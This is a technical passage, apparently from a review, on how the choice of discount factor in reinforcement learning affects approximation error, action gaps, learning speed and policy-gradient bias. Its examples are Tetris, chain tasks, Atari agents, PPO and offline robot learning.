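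As with myopia, the discount error is at most the largest reward times the difference between the two effective horizons, so this bound shrinks as γ rises.

The approximation error tends to grow with γ. Suppose that an agent stays forever in one of two states, which pay 0 and 1 per step, and that its formula must give both states the same value. The true values are 0 and 1/(1−γ). The best compromise lies halfway between them, so it is wrong by 5 at γ = 0.9 and by 50 at γ = 0.99. Petrik and Scherrer therefore assume that each round of fitting adds an error of at most εR_max/(1−γ), where ε describes how poor the fit is. A standard theorem multiplies this by 2γ/(1−γ)² to allow for errors that build up over many rounds. The total is

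$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\left[\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}+\frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^3}\right]R_{\max}$$

In their example, the evaluation discount is 0.9, rewards are at most 10 and ε = 0.01. The bound on the loss is 90 at γ = 0, falls to about 69 just below γ = 0.8, and rises to 180 at γ = 0.9. An intermediate γ gives the best guarantee, but it is a weak one, because no policy in this problem can lose more than 100.

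Almost any error in the fit makes a lower γ look better by this measure. With an evaluation discount of 0.99, an ε above 0.00002 is enough. Petrik and Scherrer doubted their own explanation on similar grounds, because the standard bounds exaggerate the approximation error when γ is close to 1.

They use a small example to show this for a similar bound. A good state gives a reward of 2 per step forever. In a poor state, the agent can stay and earn 1 per step, or collect 2 and move to the good state. At γ = 0.999, an agent that always stays loses 1,000 compared with one that moves. The bound on this loss is 1,000,000, because it counts the gain from moving to the good state at every step, though the agent can make that move only once.

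When rewards are bounded, no policy can lose more than a constant times 1/(1−γ). If the approximation error actually grows at that rate, as cR_max/(1−γ), the sum of the two errors is

$$\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma_{\text{eval}}}-\frac{1-c}{1-\gamma}\right]R_{\max}$$

For any c below 1, this sum falls as γ rises, so the highest γ is best. There is then no reason to use a lower γ unless something else makes the discount error small.

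### Rewards that come only sometimes

Petrik and Scherrer suggest that a lower discount factor helps in Tetris because rewards are sparse. Each piece has four squares and each row has ten, so a player needs at least 2.5 moves on average to clear a line. Lowering the discount factor introduces error only through the rewards, whereas approximating the value function can introduce error at every move.

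For example, let the evaluation discount be 0.99 and γ be 0.89. The discount error is about 91 with a reward of 1 on every step, and about 36 with a reward of 1 every 2.5 steps. Lowering γ reduces the approximation error by 91c, so in the second case it reduces the total error if c is above 0.4. Petrik and Scherrer get the same threshold from a more careful calculation that allows for irregular rewards. They also found that a lower γ was more attractive in a seven-state chain with a single reward than in a version with random rewards throughout.

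But a c of 0.4 is very large here. If the program clears a line every 2.5 moves, its total discounted reward is only about 0.4/(1−γ), and it would have to lose nearly all of that before a lower γ helped. Sparse rewards limit the loss from bad values as well as the loss from discounting. The argument makes it plausible that a low γ does little harm in Tetris, but it doesn't explain a fivefold gain.

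Later work on Tetris gives better evidence that the value function was the weak point. *Approximate Dynamic Programming Finally Performs Well in the Game of Tetris* (Gabillon, Ghavamzadeh and Scherrer, 2013) reviews earlier programs that used a standard set of 22 features. Programs that fitted values with these features usually cleared a few thousand lines. Szita and Lőrincz kept the features but chose the weights by playing games with many random sets of weights, keeping the best sets and trying new ones close to them. Their program cleared 350,000 lines. A weighted sum chosen this way only has to rank the available moves correctly, and may predict the score very badly.

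Gabillon and colleagues then trained policies directly, with γ = 1 and nine features designed by experts. Their programs averaged 12 million lines without a value function, and 21 million with one that estimated the rewards beyond the first ten simulated moves. The best single policy averaged 51 million, while a method that relied on fitted values reached 2,500. The researchers conjecture that good Tetris policies are easier to represent than their values. If so, the lower γ partly made up for using a method poorly suited to the game.

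### A task where low discount factors fail

Approximation can also make a low γ fail, even when the policy it calls for is correct. Van Seijen and colleagues tested this on a row of 50 states with an exit at each end, where the agent moves left or right. According to Microsoft Research's *Logarithmic mapping allows for low discount factors* (2019), an account of the same work, the left exit gives a reward of +1, the right exit gives −1, and a move goes in the wrong direction 25% of the time. Always moving left is best for every γ, so a short horizon does not make the best policy short-sighted.

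The learner estimated values from features that were each 1, 2, 3 or 5 neighbouring states wide. Features one state wide form an ordinary table, but with wider features, learning about one state also changes the estimates for its neighbours. The features overlapped so that they could still represent any value function exactly. The learner didn't need to explore, because it updated every state and action in turn, over 100,000 times. A policy scored 1 if it moved left in all 50 states and 0 otherwise.

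The tabular value function worked for every γ. With wider features, performance collapsed below a certain γ, and this threshold rose as the features got wider.

The usual explanation concerns the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. If errors in the value estimates exceed the gap, the agent may choose the wrong action. A low γ makes the gap tiny in states many steps from a reward. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) reported that the gap is central when agents act on approximate values, and that widening it without changing the best policy can greatly improve performance.

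van Seijen and colleagues tested two versions of this explanation. If the absolute size of the gap were the problem, multiplying all rewards by 100 should help, because it multiplies the gaps by 100. If the problem were the size of the gap relative to the values, adding 100 to every value should hurt. Neither change made a significant difference.

Multiplying the rewards by 100 predictably left the agent's choices unchanged, because in a learner of this kind that starts with estimates of zero, every estimate becomes 100 times larger at every stage. The test still rules out absolute size as the cause on the chain, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks, whose training can depend on the scale of their targets.

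### Uneven action gaps

The researchers proposed instead that learning fails when the sizes of the gaps differ too much between states. To see how large the differences can be, consider a simpler chain in which moves never fail and only the left exit gives a reward, of 1. For an agent n steps from that exit, moving left has a value of γⁿ⁻¹. Moving right adds two steps, so its value is γⁿ⁺¹, and the gap is γⁿ⁻¹(1−γ²).

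| γ | Gap 1 step from the exit | Gap 49 steps from the exit | Gap between logarithms, at both distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.000000000000003 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.0012 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.020 |

At γ = 0.99 the action gaps are small but similar in size, while at γ = 0.5 the largest gap is hundreds of trillions of times the smallest. Van Seijen and colleagues measure this spread by the standard deviation of log₁₀(gap) across states, which they call the *action-gap deviation*.

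They suggest that the spread might matter because training usually minimizes the squared error, which tends to produce errors of similar size everywhere. When γ = 0.5, an error of 0.001 is harmless next to the exit but determines the action at the far end. To get every action right, the learner would need to be trillions of times more accurate in some states than in others, and the training objective does not include that requirement. They present this as a possible explanation that needs further experiments.

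### Learning the logarithm of the value

The last column of the table contains their remedy. The logarithms of the two action values differ by −2 ln γ in every state, however far away the exit is. *Logarithmic Q-learning* therefore stores and updates

$$f(Q)=c\,\ln(Q+\gamma^k)+d$$

where c and d set the scale and the starting point. The small constant γᵏ keeps the logarithm finite when the value is zero. It also sets the smallest value that the agent can represent well, roughly that of a reward of 1 that is k steps away.

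Averaging the logarithms of returns biases value estimates when the returns are random. Suppose an action leads to a return of 1 or 0.01 with equal probability. Its value is 0.505, but a learner that averages the logarithms and converts back gets 0.1, so it would prefer an action with a certain return of 0.2. Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) point out in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* that the size of this bias differs between actions, so it can change which one looks best.

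The remedy is to average the chance outcomes before taking the logarithm. If U is the ordinary Q-learning target, the learner first moves its current estimate a fraction of the way towards U, and then moves the stored logarithm towards the logarithm of the result:

$$\hat U = Q+\beta_{\text{reg}}(U-Q),\qquad \tilde Q\leftarrow\tilde Q+\beta_{\log}\big(f(\hat U)-\tilde Q\big)$$

With a small β_reg, Û stays near the current estimate, where the logarithm is almost a straight line, so averaging causes little error. In the example, the estimate settles at about 0.48 with β_reg = 0.1 and at 0.503 with β_reg = 0.01. Van Seijen and colleagues proved that the method finds the correct values if β_reg shrinks to zero and the product of the two step sizes satisfies the usual conditions for Q-learning. Fatemi and Tavakoli later proved that conditions on the product are enough, so β_reg can stay constant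 if β_log shrinks suitably.

Logarithms also require positive numbers, so the learner keeps one value function for positive rewards and another for the size of negative rewards. It subtracts the second from the first to choose an action. Adding a large constant to all values would be simpler but would leave the gaps uneven.

On the original chain, logarithmic Q-learning found the best policy for every γ and every feature width. This supports the uneven-gaps explanation, although the method worked without evening out all the gaps. It evened out those for positive rewards at every γ, but not those for negative rewards. The researchers suggest that avoiding a penalty is usually a short-term matter, so the gaps far from the penalty are less important.

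### Logarithms on Atari

van Seijen and colleagues then added the logarithm to DQN, a standard agent that does Q-learning with a neural network. They tuned γ on six Atari games. The best value was 0.99 for DQN and 0.96 for the new agent, LogDQN. That shortens the effective horizon from 100 decisions to 25. On 55 games, with random repeats of earlier actions to make the games less predictable, LogDQN did better overall than DQN.

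Much lower discount factors, 0.5 and 0.1, brought no overall improvement on the six games. The researchers suspect that the agent's other settings no longer suited it, because earlier work had tuned them for a γ near 0.99. The agent may also have been too short-sighted, since γ = 0.5 gives a horizon of two decisions.

The tuning was also imperfect because it used an early version of LogDQN that lacked the correction for chance outcomes, and because its six games were among the 55 in the final test. The researchers suspect that a better fit with the scoring rule was not the only reason γ = 0.96 did well.

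The logarithm shrinks differences between large returns. With the settings for Atari, its slope is about 25 near zero and 0.05 at a value of 10, so a difference in return at 10 becomes about 500 times smaller than the same difference near zero. Fatemi and Tavakoli attribute LogDQN's poor results in games with frequent rewards to this, including Skiing, which has a reward on every step. Their version uses the logarithm for values up to about 1 and a straight line above that. On most of the 55 games, it avoided the worse of the two earlier results, and it often came close to the better one.

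### Why Tetris and the chain disagree

Tetris and the chain differ in how far away the next reward is. A good Tetris player clears two or three lines within the effective horizon at γ = 0.85, although Petrik and Scherrer call the game's rewards sparse. On the chain, the good exit can be 50 steps away, and a reward at that distance keeps only 0.03% of its value at the same γ. A low γ therefore leaves usable differences between moves in Tetris but almost none at the far end of the chain.

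Tetris and the chain also differ in their features. A weighted sum of a few board features cannot reproduce the true values in Tetris, however long the program trains, and the remaining error can grow with the horizon. The chain's features can represent the exact values at any γ, but updates to neighbouring states interfere with each other, and the errors left after long training are still larger than the smallest gaps.

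The scoring criterion also matters, because a Tetris program can make many poor moves and still clear thousands of lines, whereas a wrong action in any one of the chain's 50 states gives a score of 0. The Tetris results go no lower than γ = 0.8, so we don't know whether a much lower value would have failed there too.

Both effects can appear in a single task. Lehnert, Laroche and van Seijen (2018), in *On Value Function Representation of Long Horizon Problems*, used a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent collects pieces of fruit in as few steps as possible. They computed the exact optimal value of all 1,386,375 states and trained neural networks to reproduce these values. The agent then moved to whichever neighbouring cell had the highest predicted value. Because the networks were trained on the correct value of every state, neither a shortage of data nor bootstrapping errors can explain the results.

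The agents did badly at both low and high γ. The performance of a network with 50 hidden units fell quickly as γ increased from 0.8, while a larger network with two hidden layers worked over a much wider range. Longer training and different learning rates did not help much. The best γ depends on the network as well as the task, so anyone who enlarges the network may have to tune γ again.

Lehnert and colleagues explain the failure at high γ by a different problem with action gaps. Suppose an agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. A mistake then costs it little more than the delay in getting back, and they prove that

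$$\text{largest action gap}\;\le\;(1-\gamma^{D+1})\,V_{\max}$$

where V_max is the highest value of any state. If the task has a limited total reward, V_max stays bounded and every gap shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. With D = 10 and V_max = 1, no gap can exceed 0.105 at γ = 0.99 or 0.011 at γ = 0.999. If rewards continue forever, V_max grows with the effective horizon and the gaps need not shrink, but they become small compared with the values. (Reward centering removes most of that growth in the values.)

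This seems to conflict with the chain, where small gaps did no harm as long as they were even. The networks may explain the difference, because their errors need not shrink along with the gaps. Lehnert and colleagues only infer that shrinking gaps caused the failure, and they mention other possible causes, such as poor local optima in training.

They also prove that the set of possible value functions becomes more complex in proportion to 1/(1−γ). This theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the complexity grows as a result of the largest possible value growing, and multiplying all rewards by 1−γ would remove the effect without changing any decision.

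*In Reinforcement Learning, All Objective Functions Are Not Equal* (Laroche and van Seijen, 2018) also trained networks on the same fruit task using only 1,000 states. They trained fastest at γ of about 0.7 or 0.8. The hardest target to learn was the undiscounted number of steps needed to collect all the fruit, which was also the measure used to score the networks. With unlimited examples, networks trained on that target did well. The larger network could therefore represent it, and the difficulty came partly from the shortage of examples.

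### Long-horizon values from short-horizon ones

If long-horizon values are hard to learn directly, an agent might build them from values that are easier to learn. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) starts from a common mismatch in simulated robot tasks, where episodes last 1,000 steps but agents use γ = 0.99. Raising γ to 0.999 rarely works well, which the paper attributes to noisier estimates or vanishing action gaps.

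They prove that the value of a policy under a higher discount γ′ equals its value under γ plus a series of corrections. The first correction is

$$(\gamma'-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}V_\gamma(s_t)\right]$$

which treats the short-horizon values of later states as extra rewards. Each further correction applies the same step to the one before. With a constant reward of 1, the value is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ′ = 0.999. The first correction adds 90, the next 81, and so on, so a few terms cover only part of the distance. In a small test with estimates from sampled data, the error fell as Tang and colleagues added terms, then rose slightly as noise built up. They used the expansion to modify standard learning algorithms and report better performance.

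*Short-to-Long* (Che, Ivanovic and Pavone, 2026) uses short horizons only to help a network learn useful features. It trains four networks side by side, with effective horizons of 4, 12, 35 and 100 steps. Each network learns its own values and adds its activations to those of the network with the next longer horizon. Only the last network, with γ = 0.99, chooses actions. Its training errors do not alter the others, so the agent keeps its original objective.

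The short-horizon networks learn from steadier targets. A change in the value estimate for a state 32 steps ahead has a 21 times smaller effect on the present target at γ = 0.9 than at γ = 0.99. In all 64 of Che and colleagues' comparisons, the supporting networks' targets drifted less during training with the mixed horizons than with γ = 0.99 throughout.

The method improved the typical result on 40 of 57 Atari games. The average score rose from 0.93 to 1.06, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. A single network with as many parameters as all four together gained almost nothing. Four connected networks that all used γ = 0.99 achieved a little over half of the improvement by the end of training, so the shorter horizons account for less than half of the final gain. They mattered more earlier on. Averaged over all of training, setting every discount to 0.99 removed about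 three-quarters of the gain.

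## Learning speed against horizon length

An agent with a long horizon may learn slowly, even with plenty of data and a network that can represent the correct values. Information about a distant reward has to pass through more updates, and the returns the agent learns from are noisier.

### Sweeps and noise

Value iteration calculates values from a known model by applying the optimal Bellman equation to every state in repeated sweeps. Because this update is a contraction, at most γⁿ of the first error remains after n sweeps. To guarantee a hundredfold reduction, γⁿ must be at most 0.01, which gives

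$$n\ge\frac{\ln 100}{-\ln\gamma}\approx\frac{4.6}{1-\gamma}$$

Noise grows with the horizon too. Suppose each reward contains independent noise with variance v. Discounting a reward by γ to the power k multiplies its variance by γ to the power 2k, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of the return is

$$\operatorname{Var}(G)=v\,(1+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots)=\frac{v}{1-\gamma^2}$$

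| γ | Sweeps for a hundredfold reduction | Return variance, independent noise | Return variance, lasting noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 | 5v | 100v |
| 0.99 | 459 | 50v | 10,000v |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 500v | 1,000,000v |

The last column covers the opposite extreme, in which one random event shifts every reward by the same amount, as when a robot damages a leg at the start and limps from then on. In this case the variance is v/(1−γ)². Real tasks usually lie between these two extremes.

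Suppose two actions differ only in that one gives an immediate reward that is larger by 1, and that the variance v of each reward is 1. To estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.5, an agent has to average about 42 returns per action at γ = 0.9, 400 at γ = 0.99 and 4,000 at γ = 0.999. The later rewards add only noise to this comparison. An agent with a limited number of steps may therefore find a better policy with a γ that is too low for the task.

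The sweep counts are worst cases. If every state gives a reward of 1 per step and the estimates start at zero, the error shrinks by a factor of exactly γ per sweep, but it is the same in every state and never affects which action the agent chooses. In a corridor of 50 states with one reward at the end, each sweep carries the reward's value back by one state, so the values are exact after 50 sweeps whether γ is 0.9 or 1. The length of the corridor sets the number of sweeps, and a lower γ saves work only if the agent can safely ignore the reward at the far end.

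### How policy-gradient methods trade bias for noise

A policy-gradient method adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that increases reward fastest. It has to estimate this direction, the gradient, from experience. A discount factor can make the estimate less noisy but introduce a systematic error, or bias.

Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, studied this trade for continuing tasks scored by average reward. Their algorithm credits each reward to the actions before it, with a weight that falls by a factor β for every step back. Here β is the guidance discount, and the evaluation involves no discounting at all. The algorithm keeps a record z of the parameter changes that would have made recent actions more likely, and adds it to a running total Δ in proportion to each reward:

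$$z\leftarrow\beta z+\nabla\log\pi(A_t|S_t),\qquad \Delta\leftarrow\Delta+R_{t+1}\,z$$

Dividing Δ by the number of steps gives the estimated gradient.

By the averaging identity, discounting doesn't change how policies rank if one weights states by how often each policy visits them. So it may seem odd that β causes any bias. Baxter and Bartlett locate the bias by splitting the gradient of average reward, for rewards that depend only on the state, into two sums:

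$$\nabla r(\pi)=(1-\beta)\sum_s \nabla d(s)\,v_\beta(s)+\beta\sum_s d(s)\sum_{s'}\nabla P(s'|s)\,v_\beta(s')$$

The algorithm estimates the sum containing ∇P, which covers the policy's effect on the next transition. It leaves out the sum containing ∇d, which covers the policy's effect on how much time the agent spends in each state. The omitted sum vanishes as β approaches 1.

How close to 1 is close enough depends on how fast the process forgets its past. Let λ₂ be the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, so that the influence of the present state fades by a factor of roughly |λ₂| per step. The bound on the bias is proportional to

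$$\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta\,|\lambda_2|}$$

For |λ₂| = 0.9, where the starting state affects the process for about ten steps, this factor is 0.53 at β = 0.9, 0.09 at β = 0.99 and 0.01 at β = 0.999. The effective horizon should therefore be longer than the *mixing time*, the time it takes for the starting state to stop mattering much. The gradient estimate need not be very accurate, because a small enough step in any direction within 90° of the true gradient still improves the policy.

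Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2001), in *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, put the bias in proportion to the mixing time τ multiplied by 1−β, and the variance in proportion to 1/(1−β)². If the variance also falls in proportion to the number of steps T in each estimate, the expected squared error is lowest when

$$\frac{1}{1-\beta}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\tau}\;T^{1/4}$$

At these rates, a learner needs sixteen times as much experience to justify doubling its horizon. A lower β therefore helps when experience is scarce, as it did in planning with estimated models.

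Their experiments include a task with almost no memory. It has three states, only one of which is rewarded. In each state, one action leads to the rewarded state 80% of the time and the other action leads there 20% of the time. With β = 0, the estimate eventually pointed in a direction they could not distinguish from that of the true gradient, and its relative error was only 7.7%. Higher values of β added noise with very little benefit.

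A second task was to push a puck to a target. Maximizing the immediate reward makes the puck overshoot because it keeps its momentum. The researchers settled on β = 0.95, which gives a horizon of about two seconds, and used a million steps for each gradient estimate.

### Telling γ from λ

Schulman and colleagues built the same idea into *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), and they cite earlier analyses of it, including Sham Kakade's 2001 paper *Optimizing Average Reward Using Discounted Rewards*. They call γ a variance-reduction parameter. GAE also has a parameter λ, which people easily confuse with γ because the formula multiplies the two.

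The method estimates the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state. It starts from the errors δ of a learned value function V:

$$\delta_t=R_{t+1}+\gamma V(S_{t+1})-V(S_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

With λ = 0, the estimate uses one observed reward and relies on V for all later rewards. With λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel, which leaves the observed discounted return minus V(S_t). This estimate is noisier, but errors in V no longer bias the gradient.

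γ determines which quantity the agent estimates, and λ determines how much the estimate relies on V. If V is exact, any λ gives the right advantage on average. A γ below 1 still biases the gradient, because even exact discounted values undercount late rewards.

For a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk, the best results came with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. For balancing a pole on a cart, they came with γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99. Schulman and colleagues think λ can be lower than γ because it introduces far less bias than γ does when the value function V is reasonably accurate.

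The robot acted every hundredth of a second. With γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.96, rewards count over roughly two seconds, but the errors δ count over about 0.22 seconds. If the noise in these errors is independent from step to step, it adds about 11 times the variance of a single step, compared with 100 times at λ = 1. Lowering λ removes much of the noise without changing how far ahead the agent is meant to value rewards.

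### A missing weight in common programs

PPO and similar *actor-critic* algorithms train a policy, the actor, with the help of a learned value function, the critic. When the objective is the discounted return from the start of an episode, its exact gradient contains γ in two places:

$$\nabla J_\gamma=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\nabla\log\pi(A_t|S_t)\,Q_\gamma(S_t,A_t)\right]$$

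The action value Q_γ discounts the rewards that follow an action. The outer factor, γ^t, gives less weight to later actions. At γ = 0.99, an action on step 500 has a weight of 0.7%, so an agent that followed the formula would learn very little from the later part of a long episode.

Most implementations keep γ in the critic and drop the outer factor. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular library, including PPO. All eight left out the outer factor, and only one of the accompanying papers mentioned this. Two of the papers contained false statements about which gradient the update follows.

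Nota and Thomas then asked whether the usual update is the gradient of some other objective, and proved that in general it is not. Their example has at most two decisions. The agent first continues with probability p₁ or stops without a reward. If it continues, it collects a reward of 1 with probability p₂. Each probability has its own parameter. Writing p′ for the derivative of a probability with respect to its parameter, the three possible updates are:

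| Update | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted gradient | p₁′p₂ | p₁p₂′ |
| Discounted gradient | γp₁′p₂ | γp₁p₂′ |
| Usual update | γp₁′p₂ | p₁p₂′ |

The order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function, so the derivative of its gradient's first component with respect to the second parameter equals the derivative of the second component with respect to the first parameter. For the usual update, these derivatives are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which differ whenever γ is below 1, so no function has this update as its gradient.

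That does little harm in the example, where both components still push towards the best policy. But Nota and Thomas construct a case in which the update leads to the worst policy. An agent with γ = 0 has to use the same probabilities for actions a and b in every state. In the first state, a gives a reward of 1 and b gives −1. In the second, a gives −2 and then 100 later, while b gives 2 and then −100. Always choosing a gives a total of 99 and the better first reward, so it is best under both the undiscounted and the discounted objective.

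The usual update still drives the agent towards b. With γ = 0 in the critic, a has an immediate advantage of 2 in the first state and b has an immediate advantage of 4 in the second, and the update gives both states full weight. The outer factor would have removed the second state from the sum, and a critic with γ = 1 would have included the 100. Nota and Thomas report that similar cases exist for γ of 0.99 and higher if the task is long enough.

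The failure requires states to share parameters. In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that exact versions of the usual update reach the best discounted return if the agent stores separate action probabilities for every state and an episode can start in any state. This fits Naik and colleagues' argument that in continuing tasks, the weighting of states matters only when a policy cannot be best in all of them.

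Dropping the factor can even speed up the last stage of learning. In the long run, the remaining error under the usual update, divided by the error under the exact one, equals the average over states of

$$\frac{\text{state's share of discounted visits}}{\text{state's share of actual visits}}$$

under the best policy. With two states whose discounted shares are 90% and 10% and whose actual shares are 70% and 30%, the average is 0.81, so the usual update ends up with 19% less error. With other shares it can be slower. For policies that do share parameters, Wang and colleagues show that the mismatch in the state weights shrinks at least in proportion to 1−γ as γ approaches 1.

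### What the mismatch does in practice

Whether omitting the outer factor is a mistake depends on the discount used in evaluation. If the agent is evaluated on total reward, every step should have full weight, so omitting the factor is correct and the bias comes from the discounted critic. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, tested total-reward and discounted evaluation separately, using PPO on simulated robots in episodes of at most 1,000 steps.

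PPO experiments that aimed to maximize total reward compared critics with γ of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1. The best value was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually made performance worse. Noise is an obvious explanation, because PPO trains its critic on nearly complete returns. If each reward has independent noise with variance v, a return over 1,000 steps has a variance of 1,000v at γ = 1 and about 50v at γ = 0.99.

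Zhang and colleagues found that noise only partly explained why a γ below 1 did better. It still did better when they switched to targets made of one reward plus an estimate for the next state, in which γ affects the noise much less. They then averaged each target over several sampled actions, which ought to reduce noise further. This was mostly harmless at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 1 it significantly hurt performance in four of six tasks. The extra actions led to states the critic had not trained on, so its estimates for such states seem to have been poorer at γ = 1.

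In a further test, they replaced discounting with undiscounted sums of the next H rewards, which changes the horizon without shrinking the noise at each update. When the network learned only horizons up to H, an intermediate H usually did best. When it always learned every horizon up to 1,024 and the agent only chose which one to use, the longest was almost always among the best. This suggests that a long horizon hurt performance through its effect on the features the network learned, which is closer to the approximation errors of the previous section than to noise.

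In the discounted case, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with a version that restores the outer factor, on 12 combinations of robot and discount factor. Ordinary PPO did better on discounted return in eight of them, even though only the corrected version follows the stated objective.

They think that the late steps help the network learn useful features even when these steps hardly count towards the score. To test this, they gave the corrected agent a second output layer and trained it on the weight that the correction takes away. This layer never chose actions, so it could affect behaviour only through the shared features. The corrected agent improved in all eight cases and roughly caught up with ordinary PPO in five.

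The advantage depends on late steps resembling early ones. When the researchers reversed the sign of every reward whose discount weight was below 5% (after 59 steps at γ = 0.95), ordinary PPO lost by a wide margin in 10 of the 12 cases.

Designers who do want the discounted objective have several possible corrections. Philip Thomas proposed in 2014 to multiply each update by the accumulated product of discounts, as *An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (2018) recounts. Zhang and colleagues tested this correction, which makes poor use of late data. Wang and colleagues describe two later alternatives. Fengdi Che and colleagues trained an extra network in 2023 to estimate how much each state should count on average, which is less noisy than weighting by the step number. Tosatto and colleagues avoided state weights in 2022 by learning the gradient of the action values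 directly through bootstrapping. Both methods require the agent to learn something besides its values, which introduces further errors.

### Starting short and lengthening

If the best horizon grows with experience, an agent can begin with a low γ and raise it during training. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015), in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with DQN on Atari games. After every 250,000 steps they applied the rule

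$$\gamma\leftarrow 1-0.98\,(1-\gamma)$$

which lengthens the effective horizon by about 2% each time. The agent reached γ = 0.99 after 20 million steps, which implies a start near 0.95, so the horizon grew from about 20 decisions to 100. The comparison agent used 0.99 throughout. The table shows average scores, where each run counts with its best evaluation.

| Game | 20M steps, fixed γ | 20M steps, rising γ | 50M steps, fixed γ | 50M steps, rising γ | 50M steps, rising γ and falling learning rate |
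|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 4,072 | 6,095 | 6,150 | 6,016 | 16,124 |
| Q*bert | 7,960 | 13,031 | 12,958 | 13,997 | 14,996 |
| Breakout | 363 | 356 | 401 | 389 | 423 |
| Enduro | 846 | 996 | 817 | 929 | 1,129 |
| Beam Rider | 8,699 | 9,741 | 9,606 | 10,677 | 12,473 |
| Space Invaders | – | – | 1,976 | 1,954 | 2,750 |

The clearest sign of faster learning is on Q\*bert, where the agent with a rising γ scored as much after 20 million steps as the agent without one did after 50 million. By 50 million steps, its lead had shrunk from 64% to 8%. On Enduro and Beam Rider, it still led by over 10%.

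The Seaquest average combines two runs with a rising γ that scored above 11,000 at 20 million steps and three that scored about 2,600, lower than any run with a fixed γ. François-Lavet and colleagues warn that a low γ reduces exploration and can trap the agent in a mediocre strategy. The three low scores fit that warning better than they fit the claim that the schedule makes results less dependent on the network's random starting weights, which François-Lavet and colleagues also make.

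The highest scores are in the last column, where the learning rate started at twice its usual value and then fell by 2% at a time. No agent combined this falling learning rate with a fixed γ, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain depends on the schedule for γ. The γ schedule did not make much longer horizons usable. When the researchers let γ keep rising past 0.99 on Q\*bert and Seaquest, the value estimates became far too high and the scores collapsed.

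Later agents combined a rising γ with other changes. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) presents BBF, an agent trained for only 100,000 steps on each of 26 Atari games. It scored above the human reference on 12 of them, and Murphy called it the best agent on this benchmark as of 2024. BBF raises γ from 0.97 to 0.997, which lengthens the effective horizon from 33 decisions to 333, while it lowers the number of observed rewards in each target from ten to three.

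Together, these two changes raise the weight of the value estimate at the end of each target from 0.97 to the power 10, or 74%, at the start of the schedule to 0.997 cubed, or 99%, at the end. The agent therefore relies most on its own estimates once it has had time to improve them. The schedule for γ probably isn't what made BBF good, though. It is seventh in Murphy's list of the agent's ten design choices, ordered by importance, behind a larger network, more updates per step, periodic partial resets and the shrinking number of observed rewards.

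### Shorter horizons without a lower γ

A designer can also reduce the number of updates between an action and its distant reward without changing γ. If each target contains n observed rewards before the value estimate, that estimate is weighted by γⁿ. With γ = 0.999 and n = 50, each sweep multiplies errors by 0.95, and a hundredfold reduction takes 93 sweeps instead of the 4,603 needed with n = 1. A reward 1,000 steps ahead keeps 37% of its value.

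Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, use this approach for learning from recorded data. They collected up to a billion steps, a thousand times the usual amount, for each of four hard tasks in which simulated robots must reach a given goal. All four standard methods they tested failed completely on the hardest task, which involves moving eight cubes. Scores often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew. A network 35 times larger helped on some tasks but was not enough.

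The researchers suspected that errors were building up over long chains of bootstrapping, so they ran a test on a simulated combination lock. The lock is a row of states in which the right action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the end. The data covered the whole lock and γ was 1, so neither poor coverage nor discounting could explain a failure.

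One experiment compared DQN using one observed reward per target with DQN using 64, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. The one-reward agent's performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Both agents' estimates agreed about equally well with their own targets, but the one-reward agent's estimates were much further from the true values, and the error grew with distance from the end of the lock. Each estimate was nearly consistent with the next, but the small discrepancies added up. Larger networks and lower learning rates did little to prevent this.

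Using more observed rewards per target improved results on many of the robot tasks, with the same network and otherwise the same training. Other tasks needed one policy to pick an intermediate goal and another to work out how to reach it. None of the methods tested without this division could move the eight cubes at all.

The paper's own method, SHARSA, combines both changes. It generates several intermediate goals that resemble the recorded behaviour, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and imitates recorded actions that lead there. A variant that also uses estimated values to choose individual actions was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though it didn't master them.

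These results show that a long horizon can limit an agent's performance even with a billion steps of data, but they don't support lowering γ, because Park and colleagues shortened the chain of updates and never tested a lower discount as the remedy. The drawback of their approach is that a target with 50 recorded rewards depends partly on the 49 recorded actions after the one being evaluated, so a good first action looks bad if the robot wandered off during that time. The method therefore works best when short stretches of the recorded behaviour are already close to optimal.

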